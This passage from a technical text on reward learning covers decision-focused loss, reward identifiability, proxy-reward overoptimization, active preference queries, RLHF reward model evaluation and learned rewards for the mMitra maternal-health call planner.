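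Replacing the true reward with the learned reward $\hat r$ makes the loss zero for every prediction, because the loss becomes the value of the planner's policy under $\hat r$ minus the same value. Dropping the first term and maximizing the policy's predicted value doesn't help. With a discount factor of 0.95, adding 1 to every reward raises the value of every policy by $1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = 20$ and changes no decision. If the software caps rewards at 10, the model with the best score predicts 10 for everything. Every policy then has a predicted value of 200, which gives the planner no reason to prefer any action to any other.

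### Where the decision loss does apply

The objection is that there are no true rewards to score a policy against, but some problems with unknown rewards do have them in the training data. In the grid world of Wang and colleagues, they are in the logs. Predicted rewards affect the training score only through the policy they lead to, so adding 1 to every prediction doesn't improve the score. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the true rewards are available for every training case, although an exact planner gives no gradient when only the rewards have to be predicted. A hospital could train a reward model for new patients in this way if its past patients had rated their outcomes.

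Such records can be used to judge a planner only on what they measure. For example, a planner scored on the mMitra logs is trained to keep women listening, whether or not their health improves.

The decision loss also works for learning an attacker's payoffs, because the defender in the work of Perrault and colleagues judges patrols by her own known losses. A wrong belief about poachers can lead to a bad patrol plan that loses her animals, but it doesn't change how much each lost animal counts.

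An assistant's utility is supposed to be the person's, so it has no losses of its own by which to judge a plan. The reward model is used both to choose the plan and to score it, so a bad reward model can lead to a bad plan with a high score.

### What choices leave open

Without a standard for its plans, the learner can still fit the person's choices. A common assumption is that a person who compares two histories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ prefers the first with probability

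$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{G(\tau_1)}}{e^{G(\tau_1)} + e^{G(\tau_2)}},$$

where $G$ is the sum of discounted rewards. The learner picks the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. This is two-stage learning, and many reward functions can fit equally well.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a large family of changes that never affect the best policy. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and replace the reward with

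$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

As with the firms' payoffs in dynamic games, the added terms cancel over time, except the starting state's, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding 1 to every reward is a special case, equivalent at a discount factor of 0.95 to giving every state a potential of −20. Ng and colleagues also proved that the only other change that preserves the optimal policies in every MDP is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

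More changes to the reward function are safe when only one particular MDP is considered. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows exactly what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function, even with unlimited data.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Perfect behavior, including all ties | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
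| Behavior with softmax errors | Potentials; shifting reward between possible next states while the average stays the same |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Potentials that are equal in all starting states; rewards of steps that can never occur from the start |
| Noisy comparisons of arbitrary fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |

Errors make the data more informative here, as they did for the guard and the thief. If someone always ranks a cure above a cure with hearing loss, and a cure with hearing loss above continued illness, we learn only the order of their preferences. We can't tell from that order whether they would accept the hearing loss for certain or gamble between a full cure and no cure. But noisy data has this advantage only if we know the exact form of the noise.

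For many purposes the ambiguity is harmless. If the planner will only compute an optimal policy in the environment that produced the data, then for most of these sources, any reward function that fits the data will do. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes are random, for the reason just given. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes.

### The same choice now, a different one later

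The musician from the earlier section on environment models values a cure at 10, a cure with hearing loss at 2 and continued illness at 0. Drug A leads to these outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and drug B with probabilities 0.7, 0 and 0.3. Suppose the dynamics change while the goal stays the same. A new version of drug A always cures the illness but damages hearing more often, with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0. In a different hospital, the only options are no treatment and drug C, which always cures the illness and always damages hearing.

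| Values of the three outcomes | Drug A or B | New drug A or B | Drug C or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 0 (true) | B, 7.0 to 5.6 | B, 7.0 to 5.2 | C, 2 to 0 |
| 10, 6, 0 | B, 7.0 to 6.8 | new A, 7.6 to 7.0 | C, 6 to 0 |
| 10, 4, 6 | B, 8.8 to 7.4 | B, 8.8 to 6.4 | nothing, 6 to 4 |

All three reward functions lead to drug B in the original choice. Training a reward model on decisions can produce the one that puts hearing loss at 6. Suppose similar patients have rated their outcomes, so that the decision loss applies. With the other two values fixed, the decision loss is zero for any value of hearing loss below 6.67, so it doesn't favor 2 over 6. Ordinary regression on the same ratings would have found a value close to 2. When the new version of drug A arrives, the decision-trained model selects it, for a regret of 1.8. This decision-aware model of the goal fails because the drugs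 changed, whereas the earlier value-aware model of the drugs failed because the goal did.

The values 10, 4 and 6 are harder to rule out. They give drug B the same advantage of 1.4 as the true values do, so a musician with softmax errors would choose B about 80% of the time under either set. No number of choices between A and B can distinguish the two reward functions, but an assistant using the wrong one would withhold drug C and leave the patient ill. Most people would reject these values at once because they make illness better than a cure with hearing loss, but that judgment relies on knowledge about people that the recorded choices don't contain.

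Skalse and colleagues prove a more drastic result for rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state, so that a cure by drug A can have a different value from a cure by drug B. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives any expected rewards we choose in the new environment. With drug A, for instance, the outcome values 10, 160 and −237 average to the correct 5.6 under the old probabilities and to 100 under the new ones. This freedom disappears if rewards depend only on the state and the action, and it is much smaller if the learner has one value per outcome, as in the table. The theorem is about which rewards the data allow, and ordinary training might never arrive at values this extreme. Data from several environments reduce the ambiguity. For example, a single choice between drug C and no treatment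 would be strong evidence against the values 10, 4 and 6.

### The assumed model of human error

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how people turn their goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner can be any rule that turns a reward function into behavior, and it includes all the person's biases. The learner sees only the behavior. For every reward function, some planner produces exactly that behavior, so observation alone cannot rule out any reward function.

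Suppose the musician always takes drug B. She may value her hearing and choose well. She may also want nothing and take the drug out of habit, enjoy taking it for its own sake, or dislike it and always pick the option she likes least. Watching her in more environments doesn't help, because each of these explanations can be extended to cover whatever she does there. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem, that no policy is safe when so little is known about her reward function. For any policy an assistant might follow, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

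Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual defense against far-fetched ones, favors the wrong answers here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward function and the planner. A realistic account of a person has to describe both her goals and her many biases. The explanation from habit only has to describe her behavior, which any full account must already be able to generate. Reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner minimize instead of maximize also leaves the behavior unchanged, and makes the program barely longer. An assistant that accepted the reversed account would try to bring about the outcomes she least wants.

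This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one can construct a language that makes the realistic account the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state their results for "reasonable" languages, a term with no accepted definition. Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on this. Someone has to supply assumptions about what people want or how they err, and these assumptions can't come from behavior alone. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

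The standard assumption, quantal response, treats errors as random. People also repeat the same mistakes, and a reward function learned under this assumption will represent those mistakes as preferences.

### How planning finds the overestimates

Even if the assumptions are right and the learned reward is accurate on average, the plan can still be bad. For example, an assistant might be choosing among many plans, the best of which is worth 10. The learned reward is exact for every plan except one, which is worth 1 but has a predicted reward of 11. If this plan accounts for one in a thousand examples in the data, the average error is 0.01, and it would be the same on fresh data from the same source. But the planner selects this plan every time, for a regret of 9.

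A short calculation shows when a low error does guarantee a low regret. Write $V$ for true value, $\hat V$ for value under the learned reward, $\pi^*$ for the best policy and $\hat\pi$ for the planner's choice. Then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because the planner chose $\hat\pi$ as the best policy under the learned reward. For a one-step problem, let $\epsilon$ be the average absolute error on the data, and suppose that neither policy takes any action more than $C$ times as often as it appears in the data. Each of the other brackets is then at most $C\epsilon$, so the regret is at most $2C\epsilon$. In the example, $C$ is 1,000 and the bound is 20. If the data source is fixed and covers every action, a small enough error therefore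 ensures a good plan. But however small the error is, the learned reward can still be very wrong about a plan that is rare enough in the data.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a result of this kind for rewards learned from comparisons. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the formula above. As the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the error in the learned weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ when measured mainly along the differences between options that people actually compared. Yet there is a problem with only four actions, and a way of sampling comparisons, in which the policy that maximizes the learned reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. The theorem doesn't establish how common such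 cases are.

Even when no plan is rare, the planner tends to choose plans whose rewards are overestimated, and the overestimate grows with the number of plans it searches. Suppose every plan is worth 0 and the learned rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted reward will average 1.5 if there are 10 plans, 2.5 if there are 100 and 3.2 if there are 1,000.

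In sequential decisions, optimizing a learned reward may at first raise the true value and later lower it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain this using the fact that a policy's value is linear in its occupancy measure. Suppose a policy visits one state $x$ times, with $x$ at most 1, and another $y$ times, with $y$ at most 2. The true value is $x - y/2$, but the learned reward gives $x + y$. An optimizer that starts from zero first raises $x$ and $y$ equally, and at $x = y = 1$ the true value has risen from 0 to 0.5. Since $x$ can't go any higher, the optimizer then raises only $y$, and the true value falls back to 0 when $y$ reaches 2.

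Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped ones. They made imperfect rewards by mixing the true reward with a random one in varying proportions, then optimized each increasingly hard. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the value under the true reward rose and then fell. This figure depends on how they mixed the rewards, and it isn't an estimate of how often rewards learned from people fail. They also used their explanation of the pattern to derive a rule for stopping the optimizer early, which provably avoids the fall.

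### Coverage, caution and more feedback

Broader data are the most direct remedy, since they lower $C$ in the bound above. Covering every plan is rarely feasible, but a cautious planner needs less coverage. Zhu and colleagues give the planner a set of reward functions compatible with the data and have it choose the policy with the best worst case. The planner then prefers an option with an estimated reward of 10, give or take 1, to one with an estimate of 11, give or take 8. In the four-action problem, the regret of this policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. In general, the data need to cover the best policy well, but not every bad policy that might look attractive.

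The bound gets worse quickly as rewards become more extreme. Raising the largest possible reward from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 30 times larger, because people then choose the better option almost every time and their choices give little information about how much better it is. The method is also difficult to apply to neural networks. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) points out that the guarantee assumes bounded rewards, but a network's output may be unbounded.

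Another form of caution keeps the new policy close to a familiar one. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe that people usually choose a reward function because it works for ordinary behavior. They call a reward function a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that some reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount. In traffic control, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimized such proxies without keeping the new policy close to the reference policy, the correlation broke down, and the resulting policy was worse than the reference.

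Liu, Sun and Zheng derive a guarantee from the same definition. Scale the proxy $\tilde r$ so that its average under the reference policy is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and measure the true reward in its own standard deviations. A new policy $\pi$ then improves on the reference policy by at least

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r]^2}.$$

$\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure is from the reference policy's. It equals the squared ratio of the new measure to the reference measure, averaged over the reference policy's visits, minus 1.

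For example, suppose the reference policy picks four options equally often, the proxy reward is 1 for two of them and −1 for the other two, and $r$ is 0.8. A policy that splits its choices evenly between the two options with proxy reward 1 improves the true reward by at least 0.8. A policy that always picks the same one of those two has the same proxy reward, but it could lower the true reward by as much as 0.05. The true rewards could be −0.05 and 1.65 for those two options and −0.8 for each of the others, and the planner can't tell from the proxy which of the two is better.

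Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing $\chi^2$ led to higher true reward in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward learned from people's comparisons of model responses. The more common penalty compares only the probabilities of actions, not the states they lead to, and it was hard to tune in some of these environments. Liu and colleagues report that their own method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Both teams could measure success because their test environments included a true reward that was hidden from the learner.

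Outside such tests, the standard is still missing, because $r$ is a correlation with the true reward. Nobody can compute $r$ without knowing that reward, so someone has to assume a value. The guarantee also doesn't cover any policy that does something the reference policy never does, so an assistant that stays within the guarantee can't discover that an untried plan would serve the person much better.

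The learner can also ask for more feedback once it has a plan. From a few ratings of the plan that looked worth 11, it would learn that the plan is worth 1. Because the planner favors plans it overrates, feedback on the plans it chooses targets the most damaging errors. This doesn't uncover plans that the planner underrates, so Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about pairs of options whose differences the earlier comparisons covered poorly. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) combines active collection of feedback with a cautious planner of the kind described above. The next section covers how to choose questions.

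More answers reduce random error, but they don't correct a wrong model of how people answer. Suppose patients rate their treatment after a week, but the hearing loss sets in after a month. More ratings then bring the learned value of a cure with hearing loss closer to 10, although the musician will come to value it at 2.

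## Which parts of the approach can be used to learn human reward functions?

A learner that is trying to find the true reward function can't use it to score plans. If the learner assigns a probability to each possible reward function, it can instead score a plan by its expected value over all of them. This recovers only part of decision-focused learning, because planning with the expected reward function already gives the plan with the highest expected value.

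### Planning with the average reward

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it to a posterior distribution after observing some of the person's choices. Suppose the planner knows the transitions. The value of a policy is then the sum of its occupancy measure times the reward,

$$V_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} y_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The visits $y_\pi$ depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the reward. Averaging over the posterior therefore affects only the last factor:

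$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[V_r(\pi)\big] = \sum_{s,a} y_\pi(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\big] = V_{\bar r}(\pi),$$

where $\bar r$ is the posterior mean of the reward. So the policy that is optimal for $\bar r$ has the highest expected value of all policies, and therefore the lowest expected regret. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one way to turn a posterior into a policy.

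The mean reward can lead to a different plan from the most probable reward. Suppose that in the two-drug example, a cure is worth 10 and continued illness is worth 0. An assistant thinks that a patient values a cure with hearing loss at 8 with probability 0.7 and at 2 with probability 0.3. Under the more probable value, drug A is worth 7.4 and beats drug B, which is worth 7. But the mean value is 6.2, which makes drug A worth 6.86, so the assistant should choose drug B.

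Ordinary squared-error regression estimates a mean, so fitting rewards accurately also serves decision quality as long as the model can represent $\bar r$. Training through the planner can't improve on $\bar r$ without new information. Elmachtoub and Grigas's theorem about least squares relies on the same linearity.

The result holds only if the candidate reward functions share a common scale, because multiplying one by 10 gives it ten times the influence on the average. As in the warehouse example, we can infer that scale from behavior only if we know how erratic the person is. A high average reward may also not be what we want. Bajgar and colleagues point out that in safety-critical work we may prefer a policy whose regret stays below some limit with high probability, which a high average reward doesn't guarantee.

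The shortcut fails for unknown transitions, because the same unknown probability can apply at many time steps. Suppose a project pays 1 each week for as long as it survives, and its weekly survival probability $p$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the project's value is $1/(1-0.9p)$, which is 1.8 if $p$ is 0.5 and 10 if $p$ is 1, or 5.9 on average. A planner that uses the mean probability of 0.75 calculates a value of only 3.1, so it would give up the project for a guaranteed payment of 4. An estimate above 0.83 leads to the right choice, even though it is higher than the mean. Decision-focused training could therefore improve on using the mean, even if the model has the right form.

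That leaves decision-awareness two main uses in reward learning. One is for reward models too simple to represent $\bar r$. The expected regret of planning with such a model $\hat r$ is, apart from a constant,

$$V_{\bar r}(\pi_{\bar r}) - V_{\bar r}(\pi_{\hat r}),$$

so $\bar r$ can stand in for the missing true reward in the decision loss. One could use this to train a short formula that clinicians can inspect. However, someone first has to compute $\bar r$ with a richer model, and any mistake in that model's assumptions about how people choose passes straight into the simple one. The other use, choosing which questions to ask, has attracted much more research.

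### Two questions that each yield one bit

Suppose an assistant must choose between plans A and B, and four reward functions are equally likely.

| Reward function | Worth of plan A | Worth of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |

Both plans are worth 6 on average, so without more information the assistant can expect 6. It may ask one question, and the person answers correctly.

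Asking the person which plan they prefer (a "which" question) separates reward functions 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. After either answer, the preferred plan is worth 8 on average and the other is worth 4. The expected value therefore rises from 6 to 8, the same as if the assistant knew the reward function exactly.

A "how much" question asks whether the person cares a lot about the choice. The answer separates functions 1 and 3 from functions 2 and 4. If the person cares a lot, both plans are worth 7 on average, and otherwise both are worth 5. The assistant still has no reason to prefer either plan, and the expected value stays at 6.

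Each question cuts four equally likely possibilities to two, so each yields exactly one bit of information about the reward. A learner that wants to know the reward as precisely as possible would be indifferent between them. The quantity that distinguishes them is the value of information,

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_\pi V_{\bar r \mid \text{answer}}(\pi)\Big] - \max_\pi V_{\bar r}(\pi),$$

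which is 2 for the "which" question and 0 for the "how much" question. Because value is linear in the reward, computing it takes one planning run on the mean reward for each possible answer.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses this measure to decide when an assistant should ask a question. It compares the expected reward from acting after an answer, minus a penalty for asking, with the expected reward from acting immediately and perhaps being corrected. In the example, the "which" question is worth asking if the penalty is less than 2 and the assistant cannot try again.

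### Asking about plans that might be best

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only four steps, and two routes could be best. Both reach the cherry but not the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn every reward equally well would ask about all four.

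They keep a set of candidate policies, which they get by drawing reward functions from the posterior and finding a good policy for each. They then pick the two candidates whose difference in value is most uncertain and ask the question that gives the most information about this difference. After the last question, they plan with the mean reward.

Even information about a difference in value doesn't exactly measure the value of information. In the example with plans A and B, the difference is 6, 2, −6 or −2, so both questions also yield one bit about the difference. The method avoids this problem in practice because Lindner and colleagues assume or approximate normally distributed beliefs and then look for the largest reduction in variance. The "which" question lowers the variance of the difference from 20 to 4, while the "how much" question leaves it at 20 on average.

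Lindner and colleagues tested the method in a simulated corridor, where a robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The learner could ask for ratings of 20 short clips of movement. The table shows the regret of the resulting policies for a swimming robot and a four-legged one.

| How the learner chose questions | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
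| Most information about the difference between candidates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidates updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries to gain the most information about the reward function did no better than choosing them at random. The new method found far better policies, though it did not necessarily learn a more accurate reward function overall. It took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods, because it has to keep finding new candidate policies. Updating the candidates only once cut the time to between 10 and 20 hours but lost much of the benefit.

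The gains were smaller in other tasks. In a simple driving task, the method barely beat choosing questions by how much they reveal about the reward. On a set of standard movement tasks with neural networks and 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions in a few of them.

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) chooses questions by the size of a possible mistake. Its learner considers pairs of reward functions that both fit the answers so far and computes how much a person with one of them would lose if the robot planned for the other. It picks the pair with the largest total loss, weighted by how probable the two functions are, and shows the person the best path for each. With plans A and B, it would pick functions 1 and 3 and ask the "which" question, where the person chooses between the plans.

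They compared this maximum-regret method with one that chooses questions for information about the reward weights, using 10 questions and 200 simulated users per task. In a driving task with four weights to learn, both methods ended with equally good paths. In a task with 19 weights, where a robot crosses a building with areas it should preferably use or avoid, the maximum-regret method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. The information method's paths were still about 15% worse than the best path on average after eight questions, even though both methods had learned the weights equally badly.

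Maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer. In the driving task, simulated users gave the answer that matched their true preferences 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the information method, because the two paths in each question differed more in what the users cared about. Real people might also find these questions easier, but neither Wilde and colleagues nor Lindner and colleagues tested their questions on people.

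### Questions that suit only one task

Once the assistant knows that the person prefers plan A, asking "how much" doesn't help with the original choice. Suppose plan A later becomes more expensive, so that it is worth 3 less under every reward function. It is still better than plan B under function 1 (7 versus 4), but worse under function 2 (3 versus 4). Asking "how much" would now raise the expected value from 5 to 5.5. An assistant that asked only what the first task required has to go back to the person to ask this.

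Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single environment, and suggest that a later version could aim for good policies over a range of environments. Wilde and colleagues found that some learning carries over. In new traffic situations, the cost of a bad path correlated strongly (0.92) with its cost in the training situation, and only weakly (0.28) with the error in the learned weights. But in the building there was no correlation with either, because the robot can't use what it learns about the areas on one route to predict areas it has yet to cross.

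Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer say what should carry over. The designer supplies a function $f(R, R')$ that measures how similarly two reward functions behave in the place of eventual use. The learner then picks the question after which two reward functions drawn from the posterior should, on average, agree most:

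$$\max_Q\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid \text{answer}}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big].$$

If $f$ checks whether two reward functions favor the same plan, then in the four-function example the two draws always agree after the "which" question but have a 50% chance of disagreeing after the "how much" question. Information about the weights is the special case in which $f$ is the logarithm of the posterior probability. The calculation needs only samples from the current posterior, so the learner doesn't have to find a best policy for each reward function, which the methods of Lindner and Wilde require.

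Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of $f$. One compares predicted answers to questions, another compares the probabilities of choosing each trajectory, and the third compares rewards after removing differences that can't affect the best policy. In one test, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the result had to work on a different make of arm. In another, the learner asked about the quality of writing in a Reddit forum on veterinary questions, then had to judge posts in a philosophy forum. Their way of choosing questions beat information gain in both tests and in a synthetic one, by up to 85%. All the answers again came from simulated people, and the method assumes that the designer can describe the new setting in advance.

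Such methods save less learning when the reward has to work in every task. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person whose own reward over states is added to a different known reward in each task. Two candidates for the person's reward lead to the same best policies in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. A learner that must be ready for any task therefore has to learn almost everything about the person's reward, including how strong the person's preferences are.

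### Newer ways to choose questions

Bajgar and colleagues ask for demonstrations instead of comparisons. Their learner picks a starting state and watches an imperfect expert act from there. For each state and alternative action, it aims to find out whether its current choice is correct, slightly worse or much worse. In a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting points, a version that gave more weight to states the policy often visits reached zero regret within 50 demonstrations. An unweighted version did about as well as one that maximized information about the reward. In a smaller grid where the task could start anywhere, learning about the reward also meant learning about the policy, and it made little difference which the learner aimed for.

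Bajgar and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed for a reliable policy, which they describe as the first for imperfect experts in this setting. The bound is extremely loose. With 64 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, tolerances of 0.1 and an expert as erratic as the one in their smaller grid, it is more than two trillion demonstrations.

In medicine, *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare pairs of outcomes. It chooses each pair based on how much the answer is expected to reveal about the share of patients of a given kind for whom treatment is preferable. That share alone determines the best policy and its regret. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) goes further by selecting rewards for people to label based on how much the labels improve the resulting policy,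 without fitting a reward model.

*Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that takes less computation for problems with a linear objective, including MDPs with known transitions. Multiplying all predicted costs by the same positive number never changes the best plan, so the method looks for where candidate models disagree about the direction of a prediction and ignores its size. This doesn't require solving the planning problem. The paper proves that, if good models are clearly separated from bad ones, the method can stop collecting data earlier than one based on prediction error. In an MDP, it would still spend some effort on disagreements that don't affect the plan, because adding 1 to every reward changes the direction of the predictions but leaves the best plan the same. The method also observes costs directly, whereas a person's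 answers reveal them only indirectly.

Researchers still commonly choose questions to learn about the reward itself. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) chooses comparisons for what they reveal about reward weights, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes active learning for language models as a way to make the estimated reward model more accurate. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed 958 questions to predict preferences with 10% error when the questions were random, 563 when they were chosen for information, and 413 when they were chosen near the point where the person's preference switches. But as the number of dimensions grew, the information method eventually needed more questions than random choice.

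A better reward estimate may also improve the policy only slightly. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) reduced the error in the learned reward by 84% in a grid world and 97% on real street maps, compared with the best alternative. Policy accuracy rose by only 5 and 1 percentage points, respectively. The street maps left little room for improvement because accuracy was already about 90% before the first question.

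### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Language model developers face this question whenever they choose a reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback. They usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of test cases in which the model gives the highest score to the response people prefer.

How well a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness depends on how hard the developer optimizes the reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests this for its own benchmark at two levels of optimization. At the milder level, a language model writes 16 responses to each prompt and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. At the stronger level, a language model is trained on the reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Among the 17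 reward models tested this way, the least accurate led to worse results, but those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good language models, provided that the reward model and the language model shared an origin. When they didn't, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the language model.

The regret bound from the previous section suggests one reason. Picking the best of 16 responses makes any response at most 16 times as likely as before, which limits how much selection can favor overrated responses. Training has no such fixed limit, although developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

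Other recent studies also found only a weak link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the language model trained with it. *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar benchmark accuracy. One language model kept improving during training and the other got much worse, although the measured reward rose steadily for both. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench were better overall but did not always produce better language models. A smaller reward model, for example, tended to reward longer answers. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the new benchmark's rank correlation with results was 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. All these values are consistent with a ranking of just six reward models, so they could easily be due to chance.

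Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores good responses at 0.501 and bad ones at 0.500 ranks them perfectly but gives the training algorithm almost no signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt[3]{v}$, where $v$ is the variance of the scores over the language model's own responses. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a language model more slowly than a much less accurate one. Since the variance depends on which responses the language model tends to write, the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

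Some errors in a reward model can even help training. Suppose a language model gives an excellent answer (worth 1) with probability 0.01, a mediocre one (worth 0.5) with probability 0.5, and a useless one (worth 0) otherwise. The average reward is 0.26. In a simple model of training, the language model's score for each answer changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That rate is 0.12 for the mediocre answer and 0.007 for the excellent one, so training at first mostly makes the mediocre answer more common. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01, the mediocre answer's rate becomes slightly negative, and only the excellent answer's score rises. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that mediocre answers can hold up training in this way for an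 arbitrarily long time.

This is consistent with the result about the mean reward, which assumes that the planner finds the best policy. An algorithm that improves an existing policy step by step for a limited time may do better with a reward other than the mean. However, that reward would be tailored to one algorithm and one starting policy.

Shang and colleagues used their theory to adjust the usual accuracy measure. The adjusted version doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the worse responses all score below the language model's current average, since training is unlikely to make those responses more likely. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They used another reward model as a stand-in for what people really want, so these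 results also depend on a learned model.

### Learning rewards for the mMitra calls

The planner for mMitra, the phone service in the field trial, received a reward of 1 for every week in which a woman listened and 0 otherwise. Interviews with ARMMAN's staff showed that this reward gave similar priority to women with very different risks of pregnancy complications. In *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health*, Jain, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to learn the reward from the staff's goals.

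No expert can write out the right calls for thousands of women, so a service call manager gives instructions about groups. In the main example, each woman gets one risk point for low education, one for low income and one for not owning her phone. The manager said to move calls from women with 0 or 1 points to women with 2 or 3. A program then edits ten weeks of past records by randomly reassigning calls from the first group to the second. Jain and colleagues treat the edited records as expert demonstrations.

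The learner gives each woman her own reward for each state. It computes the Whittle indices and a soft choice of whom to call, then adjusts the rewards to make the edited calls as likely as possible. It differentiates through the Whittle index, as the decision-focused method does, but with respect to rewards instead of transition probabilities. The loss is still predictive because it measures how well the model reproduces the calls.

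The index formula for the two women in the section on the field trial shows what such rewards mean. If listening earns $R_1$ and not listening earns $R_0$, the index of a woman who has stopped listening becomes

$$m = \frac{\beta(b-a)(R_1-R_0)}{1-\beta(0.9-a)}.$$

Only the difference $R_1-R_0$ matters. With a difference of 1, the indices were 0.64 for woman A and 0.28 for woman B, who would probably return without a call. If both women are called equally often in the edited records, the learner has to make the difference 2.3 times as large for B. The manager may not think B's listening is worth that much more than A's. The learned reward represents a wish to spread the calls, and it represents that wish correctly only while the transition probabilities stay the same. If B later became as unlikely to return as A, these rewards would always rank her above A.

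Spreading the calls was part of the purpose, though, and simple rewards set by hand did it badly. Jain and colleagues gave low-risk women a reward of 0.3 in both states, which makes their index zero, and kept rewards of 0 and 1 for high-risk women. In simulation, 388 of the 597 high-risk women then had no chance of getting a call, because the planner kept choosing those for whom calls worked best. With learned rewards, only 7 had no chance.

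To judge the result, Jain and colleagues simulated ten more weeks for 2,127 women in Mumbai, with 71 calls a week, under the old and new rewards. The manager is meant to look at such a comparison and either approve the new rewards or give another instruction. In the main example, calls moved toward high-risk women, who also listened to more messages, at some cost to the others. Other instructions produced large changes in calls and small changes in listening:

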